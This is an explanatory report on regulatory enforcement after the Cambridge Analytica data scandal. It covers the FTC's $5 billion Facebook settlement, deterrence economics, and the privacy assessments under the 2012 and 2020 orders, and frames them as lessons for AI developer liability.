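# Enforcement after Cambridge Analytica and what it shows about holding AI developers liable

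## What happened, who could punish it, and when a penalty deters

In 2014 and 2015, a personality quiz on Facebook gathered data on tens of millions of people, most of whom had never seen it. The quiz's developer sold the results to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy with offices in London and New York, which used them to target advertisements at American voters. This became a worldwide scandal in March 2018. Regulators, state governments, users and shareholders have since taken action against the companies involved, and New Mexico has won a $25 billion judgment against Facebook's owner, renamed Meta in 2021.

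Nearly all of this was after-the-fact enforcement, meaning penalties, court orders or damages imposed after a violation or harm. The alternative is advance rules, which a company must follow before or while it deploys a product, whether or not anybody gets hurt. Governments have the same two tools for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and the choice between them depends partly on whether later penalties deter companies. The Cambridge Analytica cases provide eight years of evidence on deterrence, from one very rich company and one that became insolvent.

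### How the data left Facebook

In 2008 Facebook opened its platform to outside developers through the Graph API (an API, or application programming interface, lets one program request data from another). Somebody who logged into an app with a Facebook account could give the developer access to their own profile and their friends' profiles. The friends did not have to install or agree to anything. This access was on by default, though the user or the friend could switch it off in the privacy settings, according to *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), a report to Parliament by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

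Facebook announced in April 2014 that a new version of its API would end apps' access to data about users' friends. The change applied to new apps immediately, but existing apps kept their access for another year. An obscure academic app became worth money because it could still collect that data.

Cambridge Analytica knew of research from the University of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre showing that the public pages a person "likes" on Facebook could predict their scores on five personality traits. It wanted these scores for American voters but had no app from before the cut-off. Witnesses told the ICO that the firm first approached David Stillwell, an academic whose quiz had already collected a large Facebook dataset, and that he refused on data protection grounds. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the same university with an older app, agreed. In May 2014 he set up a company,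 Global Science Research, and a week later it signed a contract with SCL Elections, Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate.

The fullest account of what followed is *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. Over the summer of 2014 the survey firm Qualtrics recruited Americans in four waves and paid them a few dollars each (the ICO put it at less than one dollar) to fill in a questionnaire and give Kogan's app access to their Facebook accounts. Kogan used their answers and likes to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone. He then ran it on their friends, who had answered no questions, and generally trusted a score only if the person had liked at least ten public pages. He matched the scored profiles to voter records that SCL supplied and sent the matched file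 back. Cambridge Analytica and SCL paid all the costs, more than $500,000.

Half of the survey-takers at first refused to give the app access. Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and its chief executive, Alexander Nix, then added a promise to the survey: "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But the app took each user's Facebook ID, a permanent number that leads to the person's profile, as well as their friends' IDs and names. The FTC based its main charge on that false promise, which made the case a deception claim. Such a claim alleges that a company misled people about its product, and it does not require proof that the product itself was unlawful.

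The June 2014 contract covered 11 states. A second contract, in January 2015, extended the work to the other 39, and an addendum in April gave Cambridge Analytica the underlying Facebook data used to train the algorithm. Kogan also supplied data on about 30 million Americans to another buyer, which the public filings identify only as "Company A".

Published counts of the victims vary, mostly because they measure different things. The FTC counted 250,000 to 270,000 people who used the app and 50 to 65 million of their friends, whereas the ICO put the app's users at up to about 320,000. The well-known figure of 87 million is Facebook's estimate of the number of people worldwide whose data the app reached. Cambridge Analytica received the profiles of about 30 million Americans.

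Kogan collected the friends' data using access that Facebook gave developers. He broke Facebook's rules when he sold it, because they forbade developers to sell user data or pass it to anyone who meant to profit from it. The ICO blamed Facebook for allowing this access and for doing too little to check who used it.

### What Facebook knew, and when

On 11 December 2015 the Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica was using data from tens of millions of Facebook users in American elections. The same day, a Facebook employee who administered the developer rules contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica, and within days both confirmed that Kogan had given the firm personality scores. The employee concluded that the transfer broke the rules, told colleagues in the legal, policy, privacy and communications groups, and asked Kogan and the firm to delete the data they held. This account comes from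 the US Securities and Exchange Commission's complaint that Facebook had misled investors (SEC, 2019).

Facebook then relied on assurances from people who had just broken its rules. In June 2016 Kogan certified that he had deleted everything. In the same document he admitted that he had sold the raw data as well as the scores, contrary to what he had told Facebook six months earlier. Cambridge Analytica did not certify that it had deleted the data until April 2017. When ICO investigators searched its premises in March 2018, employees told them that some models built from the data might still exist.

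More than 30 Facebook employees, including senior managers, knew of the transfer, according to the SEC. Yet Facebook told reporters in March 2017: "Our investigation to date has not uncovered anything that suggests wrongdoing." A year later, the Guardian and the New York Times warned the company that they were about to publish stories with evidence that Cambridge Analytica still had the data. Facebook made its first public admission before they published, in a post on the evening of Friday 16 March 2018. Its shares fell about 14 per cent, from $185.09 before the post to $159.39 at the close the following Friday.

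Neither of the two American complaints was tested at trial. Facebook settled with the SEC, Kogan and Nix settled with the FTC, and the FTC ruled against the bankrupt consultancy in December 2019 after it failed to respond. The FTC, the SEC and the ICO nonetheless agree on the dates and contracts, and most of the chronology below comes from their reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Facebook launches the first Graph API, which lets apps collect friends' data |
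| 2011–2012 | The Irish data protection regulator audits Facebook and raises concerns about users' control over friends' data |
| 2012 | Facebook comes under an FTC order on privacy |
| April 2014 | Facebook announces the end of access to friends' data, with a year's grace for existing apps |
| 4 June 2014 | Kogan's company contracts to supply scored voter profiles for 11 states |
| January 2015 | A second contract covers the other 39 states |
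| May 2015 | Kogan completes the transfers |
| September 2015 | Facebook's political advertising staff ask for an investigation of Cambridge Analytica over suspected bulk copying of user data |
| 11 December 2015 | The Guardian publishes its first report; Facebook demands deletion |
| June 2016 | Kogan certifies deletion and admits selling raw data |
| April 2017 | Cambridge Analytica certifies deletion |
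| 16–17 March 2018 | Facebook admits the transfer; the newspapers publish |
| 23 March 2018 | ICO investigators search Cambridge Analytica's premises |
| 3 May 2018 | Cambridge Analytica and its affiliates enter administration, a British insolvency procedure |

### Who could punish it

No single authority had power over the whole affair, and each could reach only the part that fell under its own statute.

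The FTC enforces section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that bears on their choices. According to the FTC's (2025) guide to its powers, the agency may issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. The company can fight the charges before an administrative judge or settle them by accepting a binding consent order, usually without admitting them.

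Getting money from a first offender is much harder. Section 5 sets no fine for a first deception. The FTC must prove the deception in its own administrative proceeding and obtain an order to stop. Only then can it seek compensation for consumers in court, where it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. For years the agency avoided this slow route by suing directly under section 13(b) of the Act, which covers injunctions, and asking the judge for money as well. The Congressional Research Service briefing *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* describes how this practice grew out of the weakness of the administrative remedies. The Supreme Court ended the practice in 2021.

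The FTC can, however, seek a civil penalty (money paid to a government for breaking a law or an order, without a criminal conviction) from a company that knowingly breaks one of its trade rules or violates certain statutes, such as the children's online privacy law. But the agency has rarely used its power to write such rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* (2022) notes, so the rules don't cover most ordinary deception.

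A company already under an FTC order, by contrast, can face a civil penalty for each breach of that order. A federal court imposes the penalty, which can now be up to $53,088 per violation under *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations. The maximum for 100,000 violations is about $5.3 billion, and a service with hundreds of millions of users can accumulate violations quickly. Facebook had been under an order since 2012, which allowed the FTC to obtain $5 billion from it in 2019. Cambridge Analytica was under no order, so the FTC could not fine it.

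The SEC polices what companies with publicly traded shares tell investors. It can ask a court for an injunction and a civil penalty without an earlier order against the company. Its case concerned Facebook's reports to shareholders, which kept describing the misuse of user data as something that might happen. When it announced the settlement, the SEC said a company may not keep calling a risk hypothetical after the event has occurred. The agency had no authority over the data practices themselves.

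Britain's ICO came closest to regulating the data directly. It can demand information, order a company to change its practices, search premises under a warrant, prosecute certain offences and impose fines. Under the law that applied in 2014 and 2015, the maximum fine was £500,000. National Technology's *ICO fines Facebook £500,000* reported in autumn 2018 that the maximum had risen that May to £17 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The ICO (2018) explained when it published its first findings that companies can appeal to a tribunal and that fines go to the Treasury.

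In the United States, each state's attorney general enforces that state's consumer protection law. Many of these laws are worded much like section 5, but most also allow a civil penalty for each violation, including the first. A state with such a law can therefore fine a company for a first deception, while the FTC can only order the company to stop. A company could face suits from all fifty attorneys general.

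Private plaintiffs sue for damages, which go to them and their lawyers. Users can join a class action but must show that the loss of their data injured them. Investors can sue over misleading statements that inflated the price of their shares, or bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors. These suits depend heavily on what others have uncovered. In one investors' case before the U.S. Supreme Court, the *Joint Appendix* (2024), the record prepared for the justices, included the Guardian's 2015 and 2018 articles and the SEC's complaint.

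### When a penalty deters

Whether any of these powers could have changed Facebook's behaviour in 2014 depends on how the company would have weighed them beforehand. The standard way to think about this goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated law enforcement as a problem of choosing two quantities, the probability that an offender is caught and convicted and the size of the punishment. An offender who calculates will compare the expected punishment with the gain. Adding an ordinary discount for delay, since money due later weighs less than money due today, gives what can be called the deterrence condition:

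p × F / (1+r)^t > G

Here p is the chance of being penalised, F the penalty, t the delay in years, r the yearly discount rate and G the gain from the conduct. The penalty deters if the left side is larger.

Suppose a company stands to gain $1 billion from breaking a rule and puts its chance of a penalty at one in four. If it had to pay at once, F would have to exceed $4 billion to deter it, because a quarter of $4 billion is $1 billion. If the payment comes ten years later and the company discounts at 10 per cent a year, a dollar due then is worth about 39 cents today, so F has to exceed roughly $10.4 billion. The delay weakens the penalty about as much as cutting the chance of paying from one in four to just under one in ten.

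The values of these letters are hard to estimate for a real case, and p is probably the hardest. For a penalty to be imposed, someone has to notice the violation, an enforcer with the right statute has to take it up, and the case has to succeed. With Facebook, journalists did most of the noticing. Facebook knew the essentials in December 2015, the ICO opened its formal inquiry in May 2017 after newspaper reports, and the public had to wait until 2018. A company can lower p by keeping quiet, and a larger F gives it a stronger reason to do so. Becker's framework also implies that people who like taking risks respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to a harsher one, so very large fines may not make up for rare enforcement.

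The gain is also hard to measure, because Facebook did not sell Kogan anything. Open access to friends' data attracted developers to its platform and kept users busy, and Facebook also kept whatever it saved by not checking on those developers. That gain came from thousands of apps, almost all of which never made the news, so a penalty based on the Cambridge Analytica episode alone could be far less than G.

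Economists often recommend a slightly different fine, equal to the harm divided by the chance of punishment. If the invented company's conduct did $2 billion of harm and the chance of punishment was one in four, the fine would be $8 billion before any allowance for delay. This rule is meant to make the company bear, on average, the damage it causes, while leaving it free to go ahead when the benefits are larger. Both approaches deter the conduct whenever the harm exceeds the gain. But the harm-based rule requires an estimate of the harm, and nobody has a good one for a stolen personality score. The ICO, which also examined Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, could not tell whether the campaigns' data techniques had affected the result.

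Both approaches assume that the company can pay. Facebook had revenue of $55.8 billion in 2018, but Cambridge Analytica was insolvent within seven weeks of the newspaper stories. Lawyers call a firm that cannot pay for the harm it caused "judgment-proof", and liability does not fully deter such a firm, however large F is.

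## The FTC's $5 billion penalty

The FTC could fine Facebook because in 2012 the company had accepted an order about the same kind of data sharing that Kogan later exploited.

### The 2012 order

One of the eight counts the FTC brought against Facebook in 2011 concerned apps used by a person's friends. Users could restrict their profile and posts to "Only Friends", but Facebook still passed that information to the developers of apps their friends had installed. To stop this, users had to find a separate page of application settings, which people who used no apps had little reason to open. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) that the agency also accused Facebook of making private friend lists public without users' approval and of sharing data with advertisers after promising not to.

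Facebook settled, and its general counsel signed a consent order that became final in August 2012, with an end date of July 2032. As a first offender the company paid nothing, but it accepted four main duties:

- It could not misrepresent how far users controlled the privacy of their information, or how much of it outsiders could get.
- It needed users' express consent before making changes that overrode their privacy choices.
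- It had to run a written privacy programme that identified foreseeable risks and tested its safeguards against them.
- It had to hire an independent assessor, an outside firm that periodically tests whether a company complies with a consent order, to report every two years.

PricewaterhouseCoopers was the assessor, and it reviewed Facebook's privacy programme during the years when, the FTC later alleged, Facebook was violating the order.

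### What the FTC alleged in 2019

The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after the newspaper stories. On 24 July 2019 the Department of Justice, which files penalty suits for the agency, sued Facebook and settled the same day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) contained six counts, five of them for breaches of the 2012 order.

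Two counts concerned privacy settings. Around the time of the 2012 settlement, Facebook added a warning to its main privacy page that people could pass on what a user shared with them to others, "including apps". It removed the warning about four months after the order took effect, although apps could still collect friends' data. That December it launched Privacy Shortcuts, which let users limit posts to friends but did not tell them that friends' apps could still collect their data. The FTC alleged the same omission in Privacy Checkup, launched in 2014. At that time, an app could collect 30 kinds of information about a friend, including religion, political views, relationships and check-ins.

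A third count concerned Facebook's announcement in April 2014 that it would end this access. Existing apps, including Kogan's, kept their access for another year. Facebook then made private arrangements with dozens of favoured developers, some of whom were still collecting friends' data in June 2018, three months after the scandal broke.

The fourth count concerned Facebook's privacy programme. Facebook did not check developers before giving them data. Developers ticked a box agreeing to its rules, so the protection of users' data depended on how Facebook treated those who broke them. The government alleged that this treatment depended partly on money. According to Chopra, Facebook's internal documents showed that apps spending above a certain amount on advertising could go on collecting excessive data while smaller spenders lost access. Facebook told neither its assessor nor the FTC about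 this.

The fifth count concerned facial recognition. In April 2018, while the FTC was investigating, Facebook updated its data policy to say that it would identify people in photos if they had the feature turned on. But the feature was on by default for about 60 million users who had an older version of it.

Facebook had also asked users for phone numbers to protect their accounts, mainly for two-factor authentication, a second check at login. Between November 2015 and March 2018, it did not properly disclose that it would also use the numbers for advertising. The sixth count alleged that this was a new violation of section 5 rather than a breach of the order, so it could not add to the fine.

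Most of the FTC's counts against Facebook were deception claims, and the company could have avoided much of the case by telling users plainly that apps their friends used could take their information. Only the count about the privacy programme concerned how carefully Facebook handled user data. The FTC did not charge Facebook over what Cambridge Analytica did with the data. Facebook did not admit any of the allegations.

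### How large $5 billion was

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019) explains the sum. The FTC counted about 900 million views of Facebook pages that carried allegedly deceptive statements and treated each view as one violation. The settlement came to about $5.56 per view. The legal maximum at the time was $42,530 per violation, or $38 trillion in total. No court would impose that, so the maximum was almost no guide to what Facebook could expect to pay.

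The FTC (2019) called the $5 billion penalty the largest ever imposed on any company for violating consumers' privacy, and the Justice Department ranked it as the second-largest civil penalty the United States had obtained in any field. It looks smaller next to Facebook's income. Facebook reported the 2019 figures below to investors, and its 2019 profit is what remained after it deducted the penalty.

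| Compared with | Amount | The $5 billion penalty was |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's revenue, 2018 | $55.8 billion | 9 per cent |
| Facebook's profit, 2018 | about $22 billion | 23 per cent |
| Facebook's revenue, 2019 | $70.7 billion | 7 per cent |
| Facebook's profit, 2019 | $18.5 billion | 27 per cent |
| Civil penalties in Equifax's data breach settlement, 2019 | $275 million | 18 times as large |
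| The FTC's previous record civil penalty (Dish Network) | $168 million | 30 times as large |
| The FTC's previous record in a privacy case (Google, 2012) | $22.5 million | 222 times as large |

The $5 billion penalty equaled about 33 days of Facebook's 2018 revenue. In the year of the settlement, the company's revenue grew by nearly $15 billion, about three times the penalty.

The sum became public on 12 July 2019, when *Facebook $5 Billion U.S. Privacy Settlement Approved by FTC* (McLaughlin and Stoller, 2019) reported the vote. Facebook's share price, which had fallen 14 per cent in the first week of the scandal in March 2018, rose on the news, as MIT Technology Review pointed out. Critics slightly overstated the case when they took this as proof that the fine was trivial. Investors had known about the investigation for more than a year, so the price already allowed for some penalty, and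 the rise showed only that the news was better than they had feared. Still, they evidently did not expect the settlement to do much damage to the advertising business.

### Would a trial have won more?

The commissioners approved the deal three to two. Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, all Republicans, voted for it, and the two Democrats, Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against it.

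Simons defended the deal mainly by comparing it with litigation. According to Next TV's *FTC's Simons*, he told a press conference that the agency could take an "excellent" settlement or face years in court and probably win "far less". Facebook went further in a January 2020 court filing, calling the penalty "orders of magnitude greater" than anything the FTC could reasonably have won at trial. MLex's *Facebook's defense of $5 billion penalty stirs suspicions about FTC settlement* (2020) observed that this might strengthen the critics' case, since people would naturally wonder what else the company was buying.

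The claim is plausible, though, because the penalty depended heavily on how a judge counted violations. If the judge had counted one for each day from December 2012 to June 2018, instead of one for each page view, the maximum would have been about $85 million. Even if the judge had accepted all 900 million views as violations, the rates in earlier cases suggested a penalty below $5 billion. Dish Network, a satellite television company, had paid $2.54 per violation after a trial, a rate that would have made Facebook's penalty about $2.3 billion. In an older case against the publisher Reader's Digest, the rate was ten cents, which would have made it $90 million.

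Chopra answered that Facebook faced risks at trial too. Courts setting such penalties also weigh the harm to the public, the company's good or bad faith, its ability to pay and the need to uphold the FTC's authority, and he thought all of these favoured a higher figure. He added that the FTC could ask a court to take away Facebook's unjust gains on top of any penalty.

This last point is weaker now than it was in 2019. Chopra was relying on section 13(b) to obtain money, which the Supreme Court ruled out in 2021, when a case filed in mid-2019 could easily have still been in progress. The ruling did not affect civil penalties for breaking an order, so the FTC would have kept its main claim but had less leverage. However, New Mexico's judgment of October 2026 is five times as large as the FTC's settlement, so a court can go above $5 billion against this company, at least in a state's case.

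In his stronger argument, Chopra compared the $5 billion with what Facebook had gained, while the majority compared it with past penalties and what a trial might win. "Breaking the law has to be riskier than following it," he wrote, and a penalty equal to the gain lets the offender break even. When the FTC fined Google $22.5 million in 2012, the penalty was more than five times the agency's $4 million estimate of Google's gain. The majority published no such estimate for Facebook.

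For $5 billion to be the same multiple of the gain as Google's penalty, Facebook could have earned no more than about $890 million from all its breaches over more than five years, or 1.6 per cent of its revenue in 2018 alone. Chopra believed the true gain was well above $5 billion, because developers brought in users, users brought in advertising, and many people would have opted out had they known how. He gave no figure of his own, and nobody can say how many people would have opted out. But $890 million is small relative to Facebook's revenue, so he was probably right that the penalty fell short of the Google ratio.

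The majority may well have been right that a court would probably have imposed far less than $5 billion after a trial. If so, that weakens deterrence, because a company deciding whether to deceive its users in 2012 would have weighed the gain against the penalty it expected.

### The release and the executives

In return for the money and the new duties, the FTC gave Facebook and its officers and directors a release, meaning that it gave up certain claims against them. The release covered all the section 5 consumer-protection claims that the FTC knew of before 12 June 2019. It also covered every claim that Facebook had broken the 2012 order, including breaches the FTC had not yet discovered.

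Chopra could not find another FTC order with a release this broad. He argued that forgiving unknown breaches rewarded Facebook for not reporting them, and that the FTC could at least have made the company state that it knew of no others. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington campaign group, counted about 26,000 complaints against Facebook pending at the agency that year and was asking to see them (EPIC, 2019). The government replied that it knew of no violations beyond those in its complaint and that most of the consumer complaints had nothing to do with privacy. It could still sue over section 5 violations that came to light later, but the FTC had permanently given up claims over unknown breaches of the order.

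The issue came up again in 2023, when the FTC tried to tighten the order. The public version of its proposal was heavily redacted, and the only unredacted conduct dated from before the new order took effect. Critics asked how the agency could rely on conduct for which it had already released its claims.

The states had not signed the settlement, so the release did not bind them. In December 2019, Chopra told their attorneys general that "the ball really is in your court" (Brody and Larson, 2019, *FTC Democrat Tells States*). At the time, 45 states were investigating Facebook.

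The commissioners divided just as sharply over the treatment of Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive. An FTC order binds a company's officers and directors even if it does not name them, and they must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the company complies. Zuckerberg controlled nearly 60 per cent of the shareholder votes, and Chopra found it hard to imagine that the main decisions were made without him. Yet the FTC never questioned him under oath. Chopra contrasted this with the agency's treatment of small firms, whose executives it routinely investigates and charges, and with its case against Nix, the former chief executive of Cambridge Analytica, announced the same day.

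Slaughter wanted to sue both Facebook and Zuckerberg. Workplace Fairness' *FTC strikes $5B Facebook settlement against fierce Democratic objections* quotes her view that the FTC would do more to change the company by "fighting for the right outcome in a public court of law". ProgramBusiness' *Facebook Agrees to Pay $5 Billion in FTC Settlement* quotes the majority's answer that the deal solved concrete problems "rather than venting frustration with individuals". The deal required Zuckerberg to certify the company's compliance from then on, and a false certificate could bring him civil or criminal penalties.

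These certificates cover only future conduct, and a columnist in the Los Angeles Times (2019) asked why Zuckerberg should expect different treatment next time. The question is fair because shareholders paid the whole $5 billion, and Zuckerberg, who had the most power over the company's choices, paid only through the value of his shares. Some shareholders later sued, claiming that Facebook had overpaid to protect him.

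### The new duties and the business model

Facebook agreed to replace the 2012 order with a stricter one covering WhatsApp and Instagram as well. Its general counsel, Colin Stretch (2019), in *FTC Agreement Brings Rigorous New Standards for Protecting Your Privacy*, promised "a fundamental shift in the way we approach our work". The main changes were these:

| Subject | 2012 order | Terms agreed in 2019 |
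|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | No special committee | An independent privacy committee, with members chosen by an independent nominating committee |
| Chief executive | No personal certificate | Certifies the privacy programme every quarter and compliance with the whole order every year |
| Compliance officers | No protection from dismissal | Only the privacy committee can remove them |
| Independent assessor | Reports every two years | Also does its own testing, reports to the committee every quarter, and needs FTC approval |
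| New products | Programme must address privacy risks | Written privacy review before each new or changed product |
| Data incidents | No fixed deadline for reports | Report to the FTC within 30 days if an incident affects 500 or more users |
| End date | July 2032 | 20 years after the new order, later if Facebook breaks it |

The rules for the new assessor address problems that arose under the 2012 order. The assessor may not rely mainly on statements by Facebook's managers, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor. The FTC can remove the assessor and demand documents and testimony from Facebook without filing a new case.

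The new terms barred Facebook from using, for advertising, phone numbers that users had given for security. They also required it to get users' consent before using facial recognition in ways that went beyond what it had told them. Developers who could not justify their need for particular data would lose access.

Chopra called such terms meaningful but narrow. The order mostly required Facebook to write down a product's privacy risks and left the company to decide whether those risks were acceptable. He compared this to telling carmakers to document the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of installing them. He noted that the order would not stop Facebook from carrying out its plan to connect Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram, as long as it did the paperwork. Facebook began connecting Messenger with Instagram's messages in September 2020, five months after the order took effect. Chopra also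 doubted that the new committee could restrain Zuckerberg, since it could not veto management decisions.

The majority did not really dispute that the settlement left Facebook's business model untouched, but they said the FTC had no authority to change it. Simons argued that the agency could do little beyond making Facebook tell the truth about its practices. Christine Wilson (2019), in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, described the new duties as "speed bumps" for a chief executive she had no legal power to remove. She recalled that critics in the 1970s had attacked the FTC for acting like a second legislature, and she thought Congress should set the rules on what data companies may collect. She asked Congress to pass a federal privacy law and to let the FTC fine companies for a first privacy violation. Congress considered broad privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 but passed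 neither.

Chopra thought the FTC already had another way to limit Facebook's data collection. Under its own rules it can issue an order to show cause, a formal demand that a company explain why the regulator should not change an existing order. After a hearing, the FTC could have imposed the limits itself, and Facebook would have had to challenge them in an appeal court. The agency tried this in 2023, alleging that Facebook's owner, Meta, had broken the new order too, and proposed to stop it from making money from minors' data. The FTC was then claiming wider powers than Simons and Wilson had described. Meta has fought the proposal, so it does not prove that Chopra was right about the law.

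### The judge's approval

Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) approved the settlement on 23 April 2020. He called the alleged conduct "stunning" and "underhanded", and wrote that the allegations raised doubts about whether American law protects personal information adequately, but he regarded that as a matter for Congress. By law, he could consider only whether both sides had consented and whether the deal was fair, reasonable and in the public interest. He could not assume that Facebook had done what the government alleged, because no one had proved it.

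Kelly accepted that a trial would probably not have won a larger penalty. He had heard this from the government and Facebook, which both wanted him to approve the deal, and no one who had seen the FTC's evidence was in court to argue for more. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that the sum was too low, but he refused to let the group join the case as a party.

He added that he "might well have fashioned different remedies" after a trial. He also warned Facebook that if the FTC accused the company again, the court "may not apply quite the same deference" to the next settlement, as quoted in EPIC's *Court Approves FTC-Facebook Deal, But Says Data Protection Laws Need Updating* (2020). The FTC then voted, again by three to two, to put the new terms into its order, according to an update by the law firm Hunton (2019).

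The $5 billion was due in April 2020, more than seven years after Facebook took the warning about apps off its privacy page. For a company that discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, that payment was worth about $2.5 billion in December 2012, when the first of these breaches began.

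## Monitoring Facebook under the 2020 order

An outside firm was already monitoring Facebook when Kogan collected his data, and it found nothing seriously wrong. The FTC designed much of the monitoring in the 2020 order to correct weaknesses in the firm's assessments.

### The assessments that passed Facebook

FTC officials had made strong promises about the assessments that the 2012 order required every two years. David Vladeck, then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would check that companies were "actually meeting the commitments" in their privacy policies. A colleague said the agency did not want anyone who would rubber-stamp a company's procedures. Gray (2018), a fellow at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, compared these promises with the reports that assessors later wrote on Facebook and Google. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits"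 under FTC Orders*, which relied on redacted versions of the reports, found almost no resemblance.

Facebook chose what accountants call an attestation. Managers write a list of assertions about their own programme and name the procedures, or controls, that support them. The assessor looks for evidence that the controls exist and operate, then gives an opinion using the managers' list as the standard. Facebook (2015) told the FTC that its programme had nine assertions and 61 controls. Its assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), wrote that Facebook's management had "developed the company-specific criteria".

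Gray borrowed an example from a security expert to show the weakness of this method. An assessor checking passwords asks whether the company has a policy requiring strong ones, whereas an auditor tries to set up an account with a weak one. The assessor's question rarely exposes problems that managers have overlooked or failed to disclose, and the FTC's privacy cases usually begin with such problems. As far as Gray could tell, the assessors did not trace where users' data went or ask whether users had understood and agreed to it. A map of the data leaving Facebook would have had to include the data about users' friends that went to thousands of apps.

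The standard of evidence was also low. An assessor needed only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, and a written policy was often enough, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019). Facebook could also change the test from one report to the next. In its first report, in 2013, PwC warned that Facebook did too little to monitor the device makers that had access to users' data. Facebook responded by replacing the control, so that manufacturers only had to agree to its data use policy and no longer had to confirm that they complied. PwC found no exceptions to the new control in the next two assessments. In June 2018 the New York Times reported on this access, which for a decade had let some manufacturers retrieve data from users' friends who believed they had blocked outside sharing. Facebook argued that the order allowed this because the manufacturers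 counted as service providers.

In 2017 PwC gave its third favourable opinion, concluding that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users, according to a redacted copy that EPIC (2018) obtained. The report covered the two years to 11 February 2017, but CBS News' *Audit Cleared Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* pointed out that Facebook's executives had known of the misuse since December 2015.

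PwC's opinion may still have been accurate about whether Facebook's controls worked as designed. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes a Facebook spokesperson as saying the company had "respected the privacy settings that people had in place". Apps could access friends' data by default, so Kogan could take it without a control failing. Facebook also allegedly had not told PwC that it was lenient towards apps that advertised heavily.

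The FTC received all these reports and had the power to ask for more. Its staff wrote to Facebook in June 2015 and June 2017 to ask how the assessments covered companies that Facebook had bought. The second letter came a year and a half after the Guardian's first story. PwC replied to the first letter that it had left out independently run affiliates, except where they used Facebook's own controls. The FTC could have demanded better reports. In 2017 it accused another company, Upromise, of submitting assessments that were too narrow. But a favourable report can also protect a company. In 2015 Maureen Ohlhausen, then an FTC commissioner, argued that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it.

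Newspapers exposed the problems at Facebook and Google. The FTC took action against Google in 2012 after the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. That year PwC, which also assessed Google, reported that the company had a comprehensive privacy programme. The assessments therefore did little to raise a company's chance of being caught, the p in the deterrence condition. In 2019 Vladeck told MLex that "we probably would write them differently".

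### How the new monitoring works

Most of the monitoring under the 2020 order happens inside the company. Facebook had 180 days, until 24 October 2020, to set up a new privacy programme. It must assess privacy risks across the whole company every year, and again within 30 days of an incident that exposes users' data, then adopt safeguards against the risks it finds. Facebook's own staff also review each new or changed product in writing.

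The order also sets some deadlines that an outsider can test. When a user deletes information, Facebook must block outside developers from accessing it on Facebook's servers within 30 days, and must erase it or separate it from the user's identity within 120 days.

Facebook picked Protiviti, a consulting firm, to assess its privacy programme, and the FTC's staff and the Justice Department approved the choice. Protiviti's first assessment covered the six months from 25 October 2020, and later ones cover two years each. According to Protti's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021), Facebook sent the first report to the FTC, the Justice Department and the privacy committee of its board.

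The new order still tells the assessor to use procedures "generally accepted in the profession", much the same wording that had allowed PwC to rely on an attestation. The order partly corrected this by limiting how far the assessor could rely on managers' statements, and Protiviti also had to list the gaps and weaknesses it found. Protiviti met the board's privacy committee four times in its first six months, so the directors did not have to depend on managers for information.

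The last step is the quarterly and annual certificates. Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) explained that other senior executives give these along with Zuckerberg. Facebook's own employees carry out most of the reviews behind the certificates, and the assessor issues a formal report only every two years.

Michel Protti, who wrote Facebook's account of the first assessment, was both its chief privacy officer for products and the compliance officer designated under the order, so he helped run the programme whose compliance he had to oversee. He had some independence because managers were not allowed to dismiss him.

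### What the new assessor found

Protiviti's report, which Facebook submitted on 1 July 2021, was more than 230 pages long and far more critical than PwC's. Protiviti concluded that the "key foundational elements" of an effective programme were in place, but that the gaps and weaknesses it found showed that "substantial additional work is required".

| Period | Assessor | Conclusion | What was happening |
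|---|---|---|---|
| To February 2013 | PwC | Controls effective, with a warning about device makers | Apps can collect friends' data |
| February 2013 to February 2015 | PwC | Controls effective | Kogan collects data on tens of millions of people |
| February 2015 to February 2017 | PwC | Controls effective | Kogan completes the transfers; Facebook learns of them and does not tell users |
| October 2020 to April 2021 | Protiviti | Foundations in place, substantial work still needed | The new privacy programme's first six months |

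The covering letter, from Facebook (2021), presented the report favourably. Protti wrote that the report confirmed a "watershed moment" at the company, which had rebuilt its privacy programme instead of adding to the old one. But he accepted the assessor's three general criticisms: the privacy department had to become an independent compliance function, the company had to document risks and controls more strictly, and it had to automate more of the work.

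The first of these was probably the most serious. According to MLex, which obtained parts of the report, Protiviti wrote that in nearly all effective privacy programmes, product teams run the daily controls on the risks their products create. It added that Facebook still had to "fully establish and mature" independent standards and oversight.

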